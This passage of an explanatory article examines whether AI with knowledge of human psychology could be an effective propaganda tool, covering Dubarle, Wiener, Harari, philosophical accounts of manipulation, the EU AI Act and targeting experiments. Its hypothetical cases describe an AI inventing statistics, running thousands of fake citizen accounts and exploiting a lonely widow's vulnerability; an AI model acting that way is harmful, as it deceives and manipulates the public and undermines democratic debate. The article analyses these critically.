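# Whether a powerful AI that knows human psychology would be an effective tool of propaganda and political manipulation

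## The argument and where it came from

Propaganda is organised communication that aims to move a mass public towards the sender's political ends. Some people worry that an artificial intelligence (AI) with a firm enough grasp of human psychology could become unusually good at it. Such a machine could steer opinion, win campaigns and make people politically dependent on whoever runs it, all without force. Some of them consider the threat as serious as nuclear weapons. The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer, and people were already disagreeing about it in the 1950s in ways that resemble the current debate.

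On 28 December 1948 the Paris newspaper Le Monde published a review of *Cybernetics*, a book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener about control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer was Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic. Hardly any computers existed. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, a history of the review, notes that the Manchester prototype, probably the first true computer to run, had started up only that June, and that France had none. But machines already predicted the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, and a competent chess machine seemed feasible. Dubarle saw no reason in principle why a "machine à gouverner", a machine for governing, should not follow.

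*Règne machinal* (2021), by Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints the whole article, which shows how Dubarle expected the machine to work. It would collect information, for instance on production and markets, and combine this with the average psychology of human beings and the measures then open to the government to compute the most probable course of events. It would then pick the most favourable decision, much as a chess program picks a move. Dubarle drew on game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of players who each look for their best strategy against the others. A state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player in every game. It could make anyone else choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, "without outside violence", in the English version that Wiener later printed.

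The choice between ruin and obedience looks more like coercion than propaganda, and Dubarle had economic life in mind as much as opinion (the English version drops his mention of economic phenomena at the start of the passage). He turns to persuasion later in the review. He doubted that anyone could predict human affairs stably enough for the machine to work, and he thought only two things could steady them. The public might willingly leave its decisions to a few leaders, or it might be unaware enough for skilled players to exploit, perhaps with some device for paralysing its awareness. In Dubarle's scheme, rulers may therefore have to manipulate the public before the machine can work. He soon became more sceptical of the prospect. By 1950, Triclot recounts, he was writing in the journal *Esprit* that the means for a scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist.

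Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted the review at length and replied to it. He feared that one person or a group might use such machines to tighten their control over everybody else, though he thought the machines were far too crude to rule by themselves. Later writers tend to forget his suggestion that political leaders might need no machine at all, only techniques of rule as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if they had been designed mechanically. In the 1954 edition, Wiener described this as already under way. He wrote that United States government agencies were applying game theory to military conflict, and that new ideas of propaganda were growing out of the same theory. He suspected that the Soviet side had gone further and built the players' psychological limits into the game, especially how easily they tire, though he admitted that the evidence lay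 more in deeds than in words.

Wiener also offered the reassurance that the machine could not yet cope with the range of what people might do, and that it could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had disappeared. His argument was about the machines of his time, and it is weaker when applied to a machine that can keep track of individuals.

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, imagined such a machine. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, started from an estimate that a human being can know about 200 other people well. A machine need not have that limit, and one that knew everybody and understood how they interact would have great power to "predict and manipulate economics and politics". Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, described how such a machine could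 develop. Google's servers already held the search histories of hundreds of millions of users, and Hibbard expected these to grow into detailed models of individual minds once the servers could converse. A company with such models would not need Dubarle's average psychology. Like Wiener, Hibbard thought the culprits were more likely to be people than machines. Hibbard had already written in 2005 that intelligent machines were more likely to rule the world for a human elite than for themselves. *Temptation* (Hibbard, 2009) made this the main point, arguing that the likelier threat is a small group of people using AI to gain power over the rest. The temptations it describes include "political marketing and social manipulation" for search companies and a coup by robot soldiers for political leaders.

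Hibbard based none of this on an experiment, and he moved very quickly from arguing that an AI could predict people to arguing that it could manipulate them. The first ability does not guarantee the second, since a pollster may know almost exactly how a district will vote and have no means of changing the result.

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) argued in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* that law, money, religion and politics are all made of language, so a machine with command of language has power over all of them. They wrote that an AI could enclose people in a world of illusions "without shooting anyone or implanting any chips in our brains", and that if shooting were necessary, it could get humans to do it by telling them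 the right story. They also suggested that by 2028 humans might no longer be running the US presidential race.

In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay for The Economist in April 2023, Harari put most emphasis on intimacy as a way to influence people. He argued that people grow attached to a chatbot that feels nothing for them, and that this attachment gives it influence over their opinions. Even without attachment, people might come to rely on a single AI adviser as an all-knowing oracle and stop looking anywhere else. In *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a lecture the same month, Harari (2023) stressed that such a conversation is lopsided, because it is pointless to try to talk a bot out of its politics, while the bot gets to know the human better the longer they talk. He called the technology a new weapon of mass destruction, aimed at the mental and social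 world.

Harari's evidence was thin. His main example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job in 2022 after publicly claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine took a striking risk for a chatbot, but one case doesn't show how common such attachments are or whether anyone could use them for a political goal. Harari also compared politics to chess, where no human can now beat a computer, and asked what happens when the same is true of politics. But chess has fixed rules and an agreed winner, while the rules of the human game, as Dubarle noted in 1948, are incomplete and change during play.

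Harari is also not always clear about who does the manipulating. He mostly describes an "alien intelligence" taking over human culture, but at one point in the lecture the power goes to the people and companies that control the oracles, which is Wiener's fear with a commercial motive added. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put this version bluntly in a January 2026 essay, warning that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the essay also names four technologies that autocrats could turn on their own citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda personalised over years, and AI strategic advice. The last closely resembles Dubarle's machine.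 Amodei lists propaganda alongside weapons, but Harari makes the much stronger claim that propaganda makes weapons unnecessary.

### Language models and post-training

Harari and Amodei are writing about language models, which neither Dubarle nor Wiener had in mind. A language model is an AI system that can write and converse because its developers have trained it on a very large amount of text. Training begins with a huge set of adjustable numbers. The developers' software feeds in a stretch of text, has the system predict the next fragment of a word, compares the prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts the numbers so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this trillions of times. To write, the finished model predicts a fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again. Whatever the model has learned about people comes from this training, since nobody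 gives it a theory of psychology. Human writing is full of people explaining themselves, arguing and trying to get their way, and such text is easier to predict with some grasp of what the writer wants.

After this first stage, a model will continue any text, but it is unreliable in conversation. Developers therefore put it through post-training, which is further training that shapes how it behaves. They may show it examples of good replies. They may also have people or another AI system score its replies, then adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Post-training is why commercial assistants are polite and refuse certain requests.

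The scoring method works the same way whatever the score measures. A developer who scored replies by how far they moved the listener's opinion would be training the model to persuade. An easier way is to give an ordinary assistant written instructions, before the conversation starts, on which side to argue for. Either way a person chooses the goal, so Wiener's question of who is using the machine, and on whom, applies to language models with little change.

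### The argument in six premises

Put together from these versions, the argument has six premises, and different kinds of evidence bear on them.

1. An AI can know people's psychology, singly and in the mass. Tests of prediction bear on this: whether a system can infer a person's traits, or forecast a population's answers, better than a crude guess from age and party would.
2. That knowledge gives unusual power to persuade. Here the best evidence comes from experiments that set messages written with knowledge of the recipient against messages written without it, and AI persuaders against human ones.
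3. The power can reach a whole public. This calls for records of actual use, such as how many people discuss politics with an AI, what each contact costs a campaign and how long the effects last.
4. Resistance and rivals do not cancel it. Elections, field trials in real campaigns and the history of earlier propaganda are the main evidence, with some help from theories of how competing messages interact.
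5. The result destroys independence, meaning the ability of a person or a public to form and revise views and act on them without being under another's control. Part of this is a philosophical question about what independence requires, and part is a factual one about how people come by their opinions in the first place.
6. The harm is comparable to physical harm. This is a judgement of value, though it depends on facts about how many people each harm would touch, how likely it is and whether anyone could undo it.

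The full conclusion depends on all six premises, and no single author has defended them all. Hibbard argued for the first and mostly assumed the second. Harari imagined rival AIs competing for people's affections, the situation the fourth premise concerns, but left open whether their efforts would cancel out.

The second premise is the most likely to cause confusion because it claims both that AI persuades unusually well and that it does so because it understands the person it is addressing. An AI might persuade people by producing more relevant facts, more quickly and more patiently, than any human canvasser could, while knowing nothing about them. The psychological part of the old argument would then be wrong, but the political danger could be just as large. The remedies would differ, because limits on collecting personal data would do little against an AI that can persuade people without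 it.

"Unusual" also needs a point of comparison. A model that matched a skilled human canvasser would not be unusual in a single conversation, but it could hold a million conversations at once. Someone can therefore think that AI is no more persuasive than people and still worry a good deal about its reach.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

Much of the evidence on the second premise comes from randomised experiments. Suppose researchers want to know whether a conversation with a language model can raise support for building nuclear power stations. They recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign half of them to talk with a model instructed to argue in favour. The other half talk with the same model about something unrelated, such as gardening. Afterwards everyone rates their support from 0 to 100.

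Suppose, with invented figures, that the first group averages 56 and the second 50. The persuasive effect is the difference between the averages, 56 − 50 = 6 percentage points. The researchers can attribute those six points to the conversation because people were assigned to the groups at random. Apart from chance differences, the groups should start out alike in age, party, stubbornness and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Comparing the same people before and after would be less reliable, because a reactor accident in that week's news would also change their answers. With two groups, the accident would affect both averages and so cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

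Chance still affects the result, but its likely effect can be calculated. If individual ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is √(25²/1000 + 25²/1000), or about 1.1 points. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the researchers would report an effect of 6 points, plus or minus 2.2. With only a hundred people in each group, the margin would be about 7 points, and a 6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

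A percentage point can mean different things. On a rating scale, an average shift of six points might mean that everybody moved by six, or that one person in ten moved by sixty and the rest did not move. When the outcome is a yes-or-no act, such as signing a petition, a point is one person in every hundred. If 33% of one group sign and 30% of the other, the effect is three points, or three extra signatures per hundred people. A six-point shift in average opinion does not correspond to any fixed change in votes.

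The choice of comparison group matters at least as much as the size of the effect. Comparing people who talk to a persuading model with people who chat about gardening shows whether the model persuades at all. Comparing them with people who read a leaflet containing the same arguments shows what conversation adds. If both groups talk to a persuading model but only one model has a profile of its listener, the difference isolates the value of psychological knowledge, which Hibbard's argument depends on. Headlines about persuasive AI often leave out which comparison the researchers made.

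Participants in these experiments have usually agreed to take part, often for pay, and they hear one side without interruption. Voters can close the chat, and they also hear from the other side. A large effect in such a study is therefore good evidence that a model can persuade people who are listening, but much weaker evidence about its effect on a whole electorate. The size of the effect also doesn't show how the model persuaded people, since accurate arguments and a lie that nobody caught could both produce a six-point shift.

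## Persuasion, manipulation, propaganda and coercion

Suppose a government wants a village to vote for a dam in a referendum. It could publish the engineers' figures on flood risk. It could spread a false rumour that the mayor, who opposes the dam, takes money from a rival power company. Or it could threaten to take away the village's only road if it votes no. All three might produce the same result, and people who worry about AI in politics often don't distinguish between them.

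Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or unfairly, so it covers both the figures and the rumour. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly. *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna's paper on persuasive AI, defines persuasion as deliberate influence without force, coercion or manipulation. It takes a stricter definition of rational persuasion from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, in which the persuader changes someone's attitude only by giving reasons, the person changes their attitude because they recognise some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. The engineers' figures count as rational persuasion if the villagers vote yes because of them.

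Threatening the road is coercion, which means getting someone to act by force or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. The villagers still reason normally, and they know why they are voting yes. The rumour about the mayor is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, often without the person noticing. The philosopher Joseph Raz writes that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

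Propaganda is defined differently, by its sender, audience and aim. A ministry that runs a nationwide campaign for the dam is producing propaganda whether it prints the figures or the rumour.

### Rival accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define. One common idea is that it bypasses reason, as a subliminal advertisement is supposed to do by flashing past too quickly to notice. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), notes that such techniques almost certainly work far less well than their reputation suggests, and explains why the idea makes a poor definition. Read literally, it leaves out most everyday manipulation, because someone who is being guilt-tripped still deliberates, and the guilt is one of the things they deliberate about. A looser reading would count every non-rational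 influence as manipulation, including a gruesome picture of a smoker's lungs or a good suit worn to a job interview.

Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a broad kind of trickery. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard to meet. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of the standards the manipulator accepts. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. The usual counterexample is nagging. A teenager who asks for a phone forty times wears the parents out without giving them a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover pressure, arguing that the worn-out parents also make a mistake because they act against their better judgement. It is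 not clear that nagging always works that way.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The definition suits software, which can adjust itself to users in ways they never see. It fits guilt trips less well, because most people notice them and would still call them manipulation. A defender can reply that anyone who notices the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration, so the choice remains theirs, and that pressure they cannot resist is coercion. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up an ordinary use of the word "manipulation".

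Other philosophers define manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. This definition covers nagging but leaves out Iago's deception of Othello. Others accept that manipulation comes in two forms with little in common. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book that the Stanford survey discusses, doubts that any strict definition will work. Cohen argues that the word fits better the more an influence resembles operating a mechanism, for instance by getting into someone's head or exploiting their weaknesses.

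AI complicates many of these accounts because they assume a manipulator with intentions. Suppose the government tells a language model to raise support for the dam, rewards whatever replies work, and ends up with a model that frightens elderly villagers, which nobody planned. McKenna would treat the AI as a persuasive technology, like radio, and its operator as the persuader. This is less satisfying when the operator doesn't know what the model is telling people. Michael Klenk has proposed that manipulators are negligent, in that they influence people without caring whether their method shows those people any good reasons. A campaign that rewarded a model purely for changing people's opinions would fit that description well.

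### Two accounts of propaganda

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist whose book on propaganda appeared in English in 1965, saw it as psychological manipulation on the scale of a society. *Technique and Control*, a study of his work, explains that he thought the purpose of propaganda was to make people act, even if they only voted or cheered for the leader, and that ideology merely supplied the slogans. In his account, propaganda works through groups, must be continuous, and hardens people's opinions until they mistake them for their own conclusions. Ellul accepted that it could serve good causes, but he believed that even then it wore away people's ability to judge for themselves.

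Ellul thought rival persuaders might cancel each other out if propaganda were a debate of ideas, but he believed it was not. He compared its target to a boxer who takes a left hook and then a right, and gets groggier. He thought people then escape either by giving up on politics or by committing themselves entirely to one side. This is a striking picture of a polarised country, but the comparison is not evidence that opposing propaganda adds to the effect of the propaganda it opposes.

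In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), the American philosopher Jason Stanley worries most about contributions to public debate that claim to serve a political ideal, such as freedom or objectivity, while tending to undermine it. Such propaganda need not be false, and the people who spread it may sincerely believe it. Ellul's account can include a vaccination drive that relies on slogans and group pressure, but this is probably not the kind of propaganda that most worries Stanley, because it is hard to name an ideal that the drive both claims to serve and undermines.

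### Four test cases

If the dam referendum were national and the government had a capable AI, it could use a chatbot that argues for the dam with invented flood statistics. This is clearly manipulation on Noggle's account, because the operator is trying to make voters believe things it knows to be false. It also fits Susser and colleagues' definition, because voters know that the chatbot is arguing with them but not that the numbers are invented. Only the literal version of the bypassing account has trouble counting this as manipulation, because a voter might reason flawlessly from false numbers to the wrong conclusion. That is a good reason for a definition of manipulation to include influence that subverts reasoning.

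It is less clear whether this is manipulation if the model makes up the numbers without being asked, as language models sometimes do. On Noggle's 1996 account, nobody has tried to mislead anyone in that case. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, judge by whether the resulting mental state is actually faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it.

Next, suppose the AI runs ten thousand social media accounts, each posing as an ordinary citizen who supports the dam. Every argument they post may be true, but the AI deceives readers about who is speaking and how many speakers there are. This creates a false consensus, the appearance that many independent people agree. Other citizens' opinions are some evidence about a dam, so readers are again reasoning from bad evidence, and Noggle's account and the hidden-influence account again agree. Ellul considered the group crucial for turning opinion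 into action, and here the government fabricates that group. Stanley's definition fits unusually well, because the accounts look like free public debate while making real debate harder.

Philosophers disagree more about **a true message that arrives at a moment of loneliness**. Say the AI infers from a widow's late-night posts that she is lonely, and picks that moment to tell her, truthfully, that the local supporters of the dam meet on Thursdays and welcome newcomers. On the looser bypassing account this is manipulation, since her loneliness is no reason to want a dam. But on that account it would also be wrong for a human canvasser to call in the evening because people are more relaxed then. Noggle's verdict depends on the message. If her wish for company makes the dam itself seem attractive, her feelings have misled her. If the AI had instead told her that the government was about to close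 the village's day centre, her loneliness would be a good reason to care, whatever the timing.

Susser and colleagues' definition fits the widow's case best, because the software exploits a weakness and she cannot see it doing so. Under this definition, the message would no longer be manipulation if it began by explaining that the software had chosen this moment because she seemed lonely, though it would presumably no longer work very well.

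The widow's case is the only one of the four that requires any knowledge of the individual. A campaign can invent statistics or citizens without a profile of anybody. So to defend the psychological part of the old argument, someone would have to show that cases like the widow's are common and effective, and evidence about AI-generated falsehoods does little to settle that.

Finally, the government could run **an open advocate**, a chatbot that declares its support for the dam and cites true facts, but only those that favour its side. On most accounts this isn't manipulation, because the chatbot gives reasons and is open about its side and purpose. Ellul would still count it as propaganda if the government ran it relentlessly across the country to win votes.

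*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a "rational manipulator" who sincerely argues for a conclusion but deliberately leaves out a true fact for fear that the listener will take it as evidence for the other side. Breakey counts this as manipulation only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Politicians and salespeople are usually exempt, because everyone expects them to argue one side. So is a chatbot that carries the dam campaign's name, but an assistant that people consult as a neutral adviser would not be, even if it used exactly the same facts. Breakey also allows a speaker with little time to leave things out, but this excuse is weaker in long or repeated conversations, and a chatbot is rarely short of time.

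Mitchell, writing alone, adds that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead people even when the sender uses only rational persuasion. If the chatbot talks to farmers only about irrigation and to townspeople only about cheap electricity, each group hears a true account but gets a poor idea of what the dam is for.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives 2 August 2025 as the date when fines became possible. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the amending regulation of July 2026 left the wording of point (a) unchanged. The regulation added two other bans, on AI systems that generate sexual images of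 people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both were set to apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* break point (a) into four conditions. All four must be met, and the technique must plausibly cause the distorted behaviour, which must in turn plausibly cause the harm. The guidelines are not binding, as BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) notes, but they are the Commission's own reading of the law, which it formally adopted in July 2025.

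1. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. This covers a campaign that uses a system as well as the company that supplies it. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act's general exceptions, including the one for national security, apply here too.
2. The system must use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The Commission understands manipulative techniques as those that aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances. They count even if the person notices them but cannot resist, so the legal test is wider than Susser and colleagues' definition. Despite the word "purposefully", no human need have intended the manipulation, since a system may pick it up from its training data.
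3. The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. That means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which goes through the guidelines in detail, explains that a minor influence is not enough. A system may also appeal to people's emotions, provided that it is transparent and gives accurate information.
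4. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines recognise physical, psychological, and financial or economic harm. Whether it is significant depends on such things as its severity and scale, how vulnerable the people are, and whether anyone can reverse it.

The open advocate for the dam is almost certainly legal, because it declares its side and its facts are accurate. The other three uses would probably meet the second condition. Invented statistics are deceptive, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes an exception for a model's accidental falsehoods if its provider has warned users about them. Wiggin reports that the guidelines' examples of systems the ban could cover include chatbots that impersonate others, and an army of fake citizens is similar. The Commission also gives an example close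 to the widow's case, in which a system tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data or exploits their individual vulnerabilities. Article 5(1)(b), which protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, might also help her, though probably not a lonely student.

Political cases are more likely to fail on the fourth condition. The harm would be physical if a chatbot invented facts about a vaccine and people fell ill as a result, and financial if the widow gave the campaign her savings. But when someone votes for a dam they would otherwise have opposed, it is hard to say which of the three kinds of harm they have suffered. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly observes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing "significant harm" in the Act's sense. Yet it also suggests that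 the ban could cover deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video) spread without a label on matters of public interest, which makes more sense if damage to public debate can count as harm.

A regulator could try that argument, since the text covers harm to groups. But the Commission wants all the Article 5 bans read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

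## Knowing the individual and targeting messages to the person

The dam campaign's message to the lonely widow is an example of personal targeting, which means choosing or writing a message to fit what the sender knows about one person. To do this, a campaign has to work out something the voter never told it, then find a message that moves this voter further than the one it would send to everybody. Researchers have been able to infer people's traits moderately well for more than a decade, but it is much less clear that matching messages to those traits makes them much more persuasive. In the largest experiment with language models discussed here, which used people's opinions and personal details but no personality scores, personalisation added very little.

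### From Likes to personality traits

Psychologists usually describe personality by five traits, known as the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). They normally measure these with a questionnaire, but no campaign can get millions of voters to fill one in. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) showed that Facebook Likes could partly replace the questionnaire. Over 58,000 volunteers gave the researchers their Likes, personal details such as age and political views, and their results on several psychological tests. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, the researchers then worked roughly as follows.

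1. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,000 Likes, with a 1 wherever the user had liked the thing and a 0 everywhere else.
2. They compressed the table with singular value decomposition, a technique that finds combinations of Likes that tend to go together. This left each user with 100 numbers, one per combination, in place of 55,000 ones and zeros.
3. They used the volunteers' test results to calculate how much weight each of the 100 numbers should get in order to reproduce a trait, such as extraversion, as closely as possible.
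4. The same weights then give an estimate for anybody whose Likes are available, including people who have never taken a test.

The method can predict traits from Likes without anyone having to explain why a particular Like goes with a particular trait. It distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases, and African Americans from white Americans in 95%. It was less accurate for personality. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports correlations between predicted and measured traits of 0.29 to 0.43, where 0 would mean a worthless prediction and 1 a perfect one. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a pooled analysis of other studies with similar results, where the average correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

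A correlation of 0.4 means that the prediction accounts for only 16% of the variation in people's test scores (0.4 squared is 0.16). If a campaign just wanted to sort voters into a more extraverted half and a less extraverted half, the prediction would put about 63% of them in the correct half, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This assumes that the trait and the prediction both follow bell curves.

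*Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* repeats a well-known claim that an algorithm with 300 Likes can judge someone's personality more accurately than their spouse can. This may well be true, but the predictions could still be imprecise if spouses are also fairly poor at guessing questionnaire answers. Some of the error also comes from the questionnaire itself. For openness, the prediction by Kosinski and colleagues was almost as accurate as using a person's first score on a standard test to predict their second.

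### Selling cosmetics to introverts

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such inferences could be used to change what people do. Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes but not by their personality, so the researchers used a database of millions of users' Likes and questionnaire scores to find Likes whose users had unusually high or low average scores. Liking "Stargate" or "Computers" was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. The researchers then showed women in both groups adverts for a British beauty retailer, some written to appeal to extraverts and others to introverts.

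The campaign reached about 3.1 million people, of whom 390 bought something. Women who saw an advert that matched their presumed personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one, with about 15 purchases per 100,000 women compared with 10. Matching made no difference to the number of clicks.

Tailored adverts also did better in two further campaigns. Matching the advert for a crossword app to people's openness raised installations by about a third, though mainly among people low in openness. The other campaign was for a puzzle game whose existing audience was unusually introverted. A message about winding down after a hard day did better than the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!", with 0.37% of people installing the game compared with 0.32%.

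These comparisons are fair only if the extraverts who saw one advert resembled the extraverts who saw the other. Eckles and colleagues objected that they might not have, because Facebook had not assigned people to adverts at random. Facebook auctions each opportunity to show a user an advert, and the winner depends partly on the advertisers' bids and partly on a prediction of how that user will respond to each advert. Two adverts aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people.

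Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how often two campaigns in a test reach different kinds of people. Several of the researchers work for Meta, which owns Facebook, and they had access to data that outsiders lack. They examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared one campaign with another. The two audiences differed by more than a common threshold for a meaningful gap in 22% of the comparisons of user characteristics, compared with 0.16% in tests of an advert against no advert.

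Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's delivery system was extremely unlikely to have produced the same pattern in several studies with different methods. In the beauty retailer's campaign, each advert did better with the audience it matched, which a better advert or a keener audience would not explain. But a system that predicts each user's response to each advert might have found better customers specifically where the advert and audience matched, so we cannot tell from the experiments how much of the gain came from the wording. A cleaner repeat looks possible, since Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in the 20 tests that gave both campaigns identical and tightly restricted settings.

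Political consultants were already selling psychological targeting when this study appeared. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts that in 2016 Alexander Nix, chief executive of the little-known company Cambridge Analytica, was promoting its supposed success at swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities. The company worked on Donald Trump's presidential campaign that year and folded in 2018, after several countries had opened investigations. *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical* summarises a Guardian article based on the account of a former employee, Christopher Wylie. The article reported that the company had improperly taken data from Facebook and built psychological profiles of 230 million Americans.

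A British parliamentary committee concluded that relentless targeting of people's fears and prejudices is "more invasive than obviously false information" and contributes to a democratic crisis. The committee was judging how objectionable the practice is, which does not depend on how many votes the company changed. A sales pitch and a former employee's account of what the company built are both poor evidence that the product worked. Matz and colleagues themselves called it uncertain whether, as the press had reported, one of the 2016 presidential campaigns used psychological profiles to keep people from voting. Another reason for doubt is that a campaign that infers voters' personalities will often get them wrong.

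### How much targeting can gain

Targeting helps only if different messages work best on different people. Even if some people are easier to persuade than others, the same message could still work best on all of them.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of voters and two messages about a dam. Message A, about flood safety, moves the first group by 6 points and the second by 2. Message B, about cheap electricity, moves them by 2 and 6. Sending either message to everybody produces an average shift of 4 points. If the campaign knows which group each voter belongs to, it can send everyone the better message and produce a shift of 6. If its profiles are right only 70% of the time, 30% of voters get the worse message, and the average shift is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. The gain from targeting falls from 2 points to 0.8, even though the profiles are considerably better than chance.

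Now suppose the groups are more alike. Message A moves the first group by 5 points and the second by 4, and message B moves them by 4 and 4.5. The best single message is A, which averages 4.5. Perfect targeting would raise the average to 4.75, a gain of 0.25 points. If the profiles are right 70% of the time, the first group moves by 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7 points and the second by 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.35. The average is then 4.525, a gain of 0.025 points over sending everyone message A.

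The last row of the table uses the 63% accuracy that corresponds to a correlation of 0.4.

| Average shift in points | Large differences between groups | Small differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Best single message for everybody | 4 | 4.5 |
| Targeting, profiles always right | 6 | 4.75 |
| Targeting, profiles right 70% of the time | 4.8 | 4.525 |
| Targeting, profiles right 63% of the time | 4.52 | 4.47 |

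In the bottom right-hand corner, targeting does slightly worse than sending message A to everyone. The campaign gains half a point for each person in the second group who gets B, but loses a point for each person in the first group who does. With these figures, targeting helps only if the profiles are right more than two-thirds of the time. A campaign can do better by targeting only people with extreme scores, as Matz and colleagues did with their choice of Likes, but this leaves out everyone in the middle.

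Personalising a message for the wrong kind of person can also put the reader off. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people social media posts from cancer charities and let them donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some to a very different kind of person, and some to nobody in particular. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailoring posts to the wrong kind of person made them less effective. Correct personalisation helped only in the second experiment, with 642 participants.

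### Language models with personal data

The dam example assumes the campaign has two fixed messages. A language model can write a new message for each person, which might greatly increase the difference between the best general message and the best individual one.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that recruited 900 people for short online debates. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, arguing for or against a proposition such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned the topic and side at random. In half the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to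 5 before and after the debate.

GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had the six facts. The odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were then 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. This means that when the model and a human debater were not equally persuasive, the model was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 divided by 2.812). Without the facts, GPT-4 was not detectably more persuasive than a human, and human debaters did not detectably benefit from having them.

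Testing whether the personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive requires a direct comparison between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without them. The original paper said the data did make it more persuasive, and reported a P value of 0.04 for this comparison, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise by chance 4% of the time if the data had no effect. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) announced that this was a calculation error and that the correct value was 0.07. The personal data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% range runs from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise. The correction states that this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage from personalisation. The estimate still points towards a benefit, but with only about 150 people in each group, the experiment could not distinguish a large effect from almost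 none.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had far more participants, with 76,977 British adults in three experiments. Models tried to change people's views on political issues, and the researchers randomised whether the model had personal information to work with. They tried three methods:

- They gave the model the person's initial rating of the issue and the person's own written explanation for it.
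- They trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further facts, such as the participant's age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
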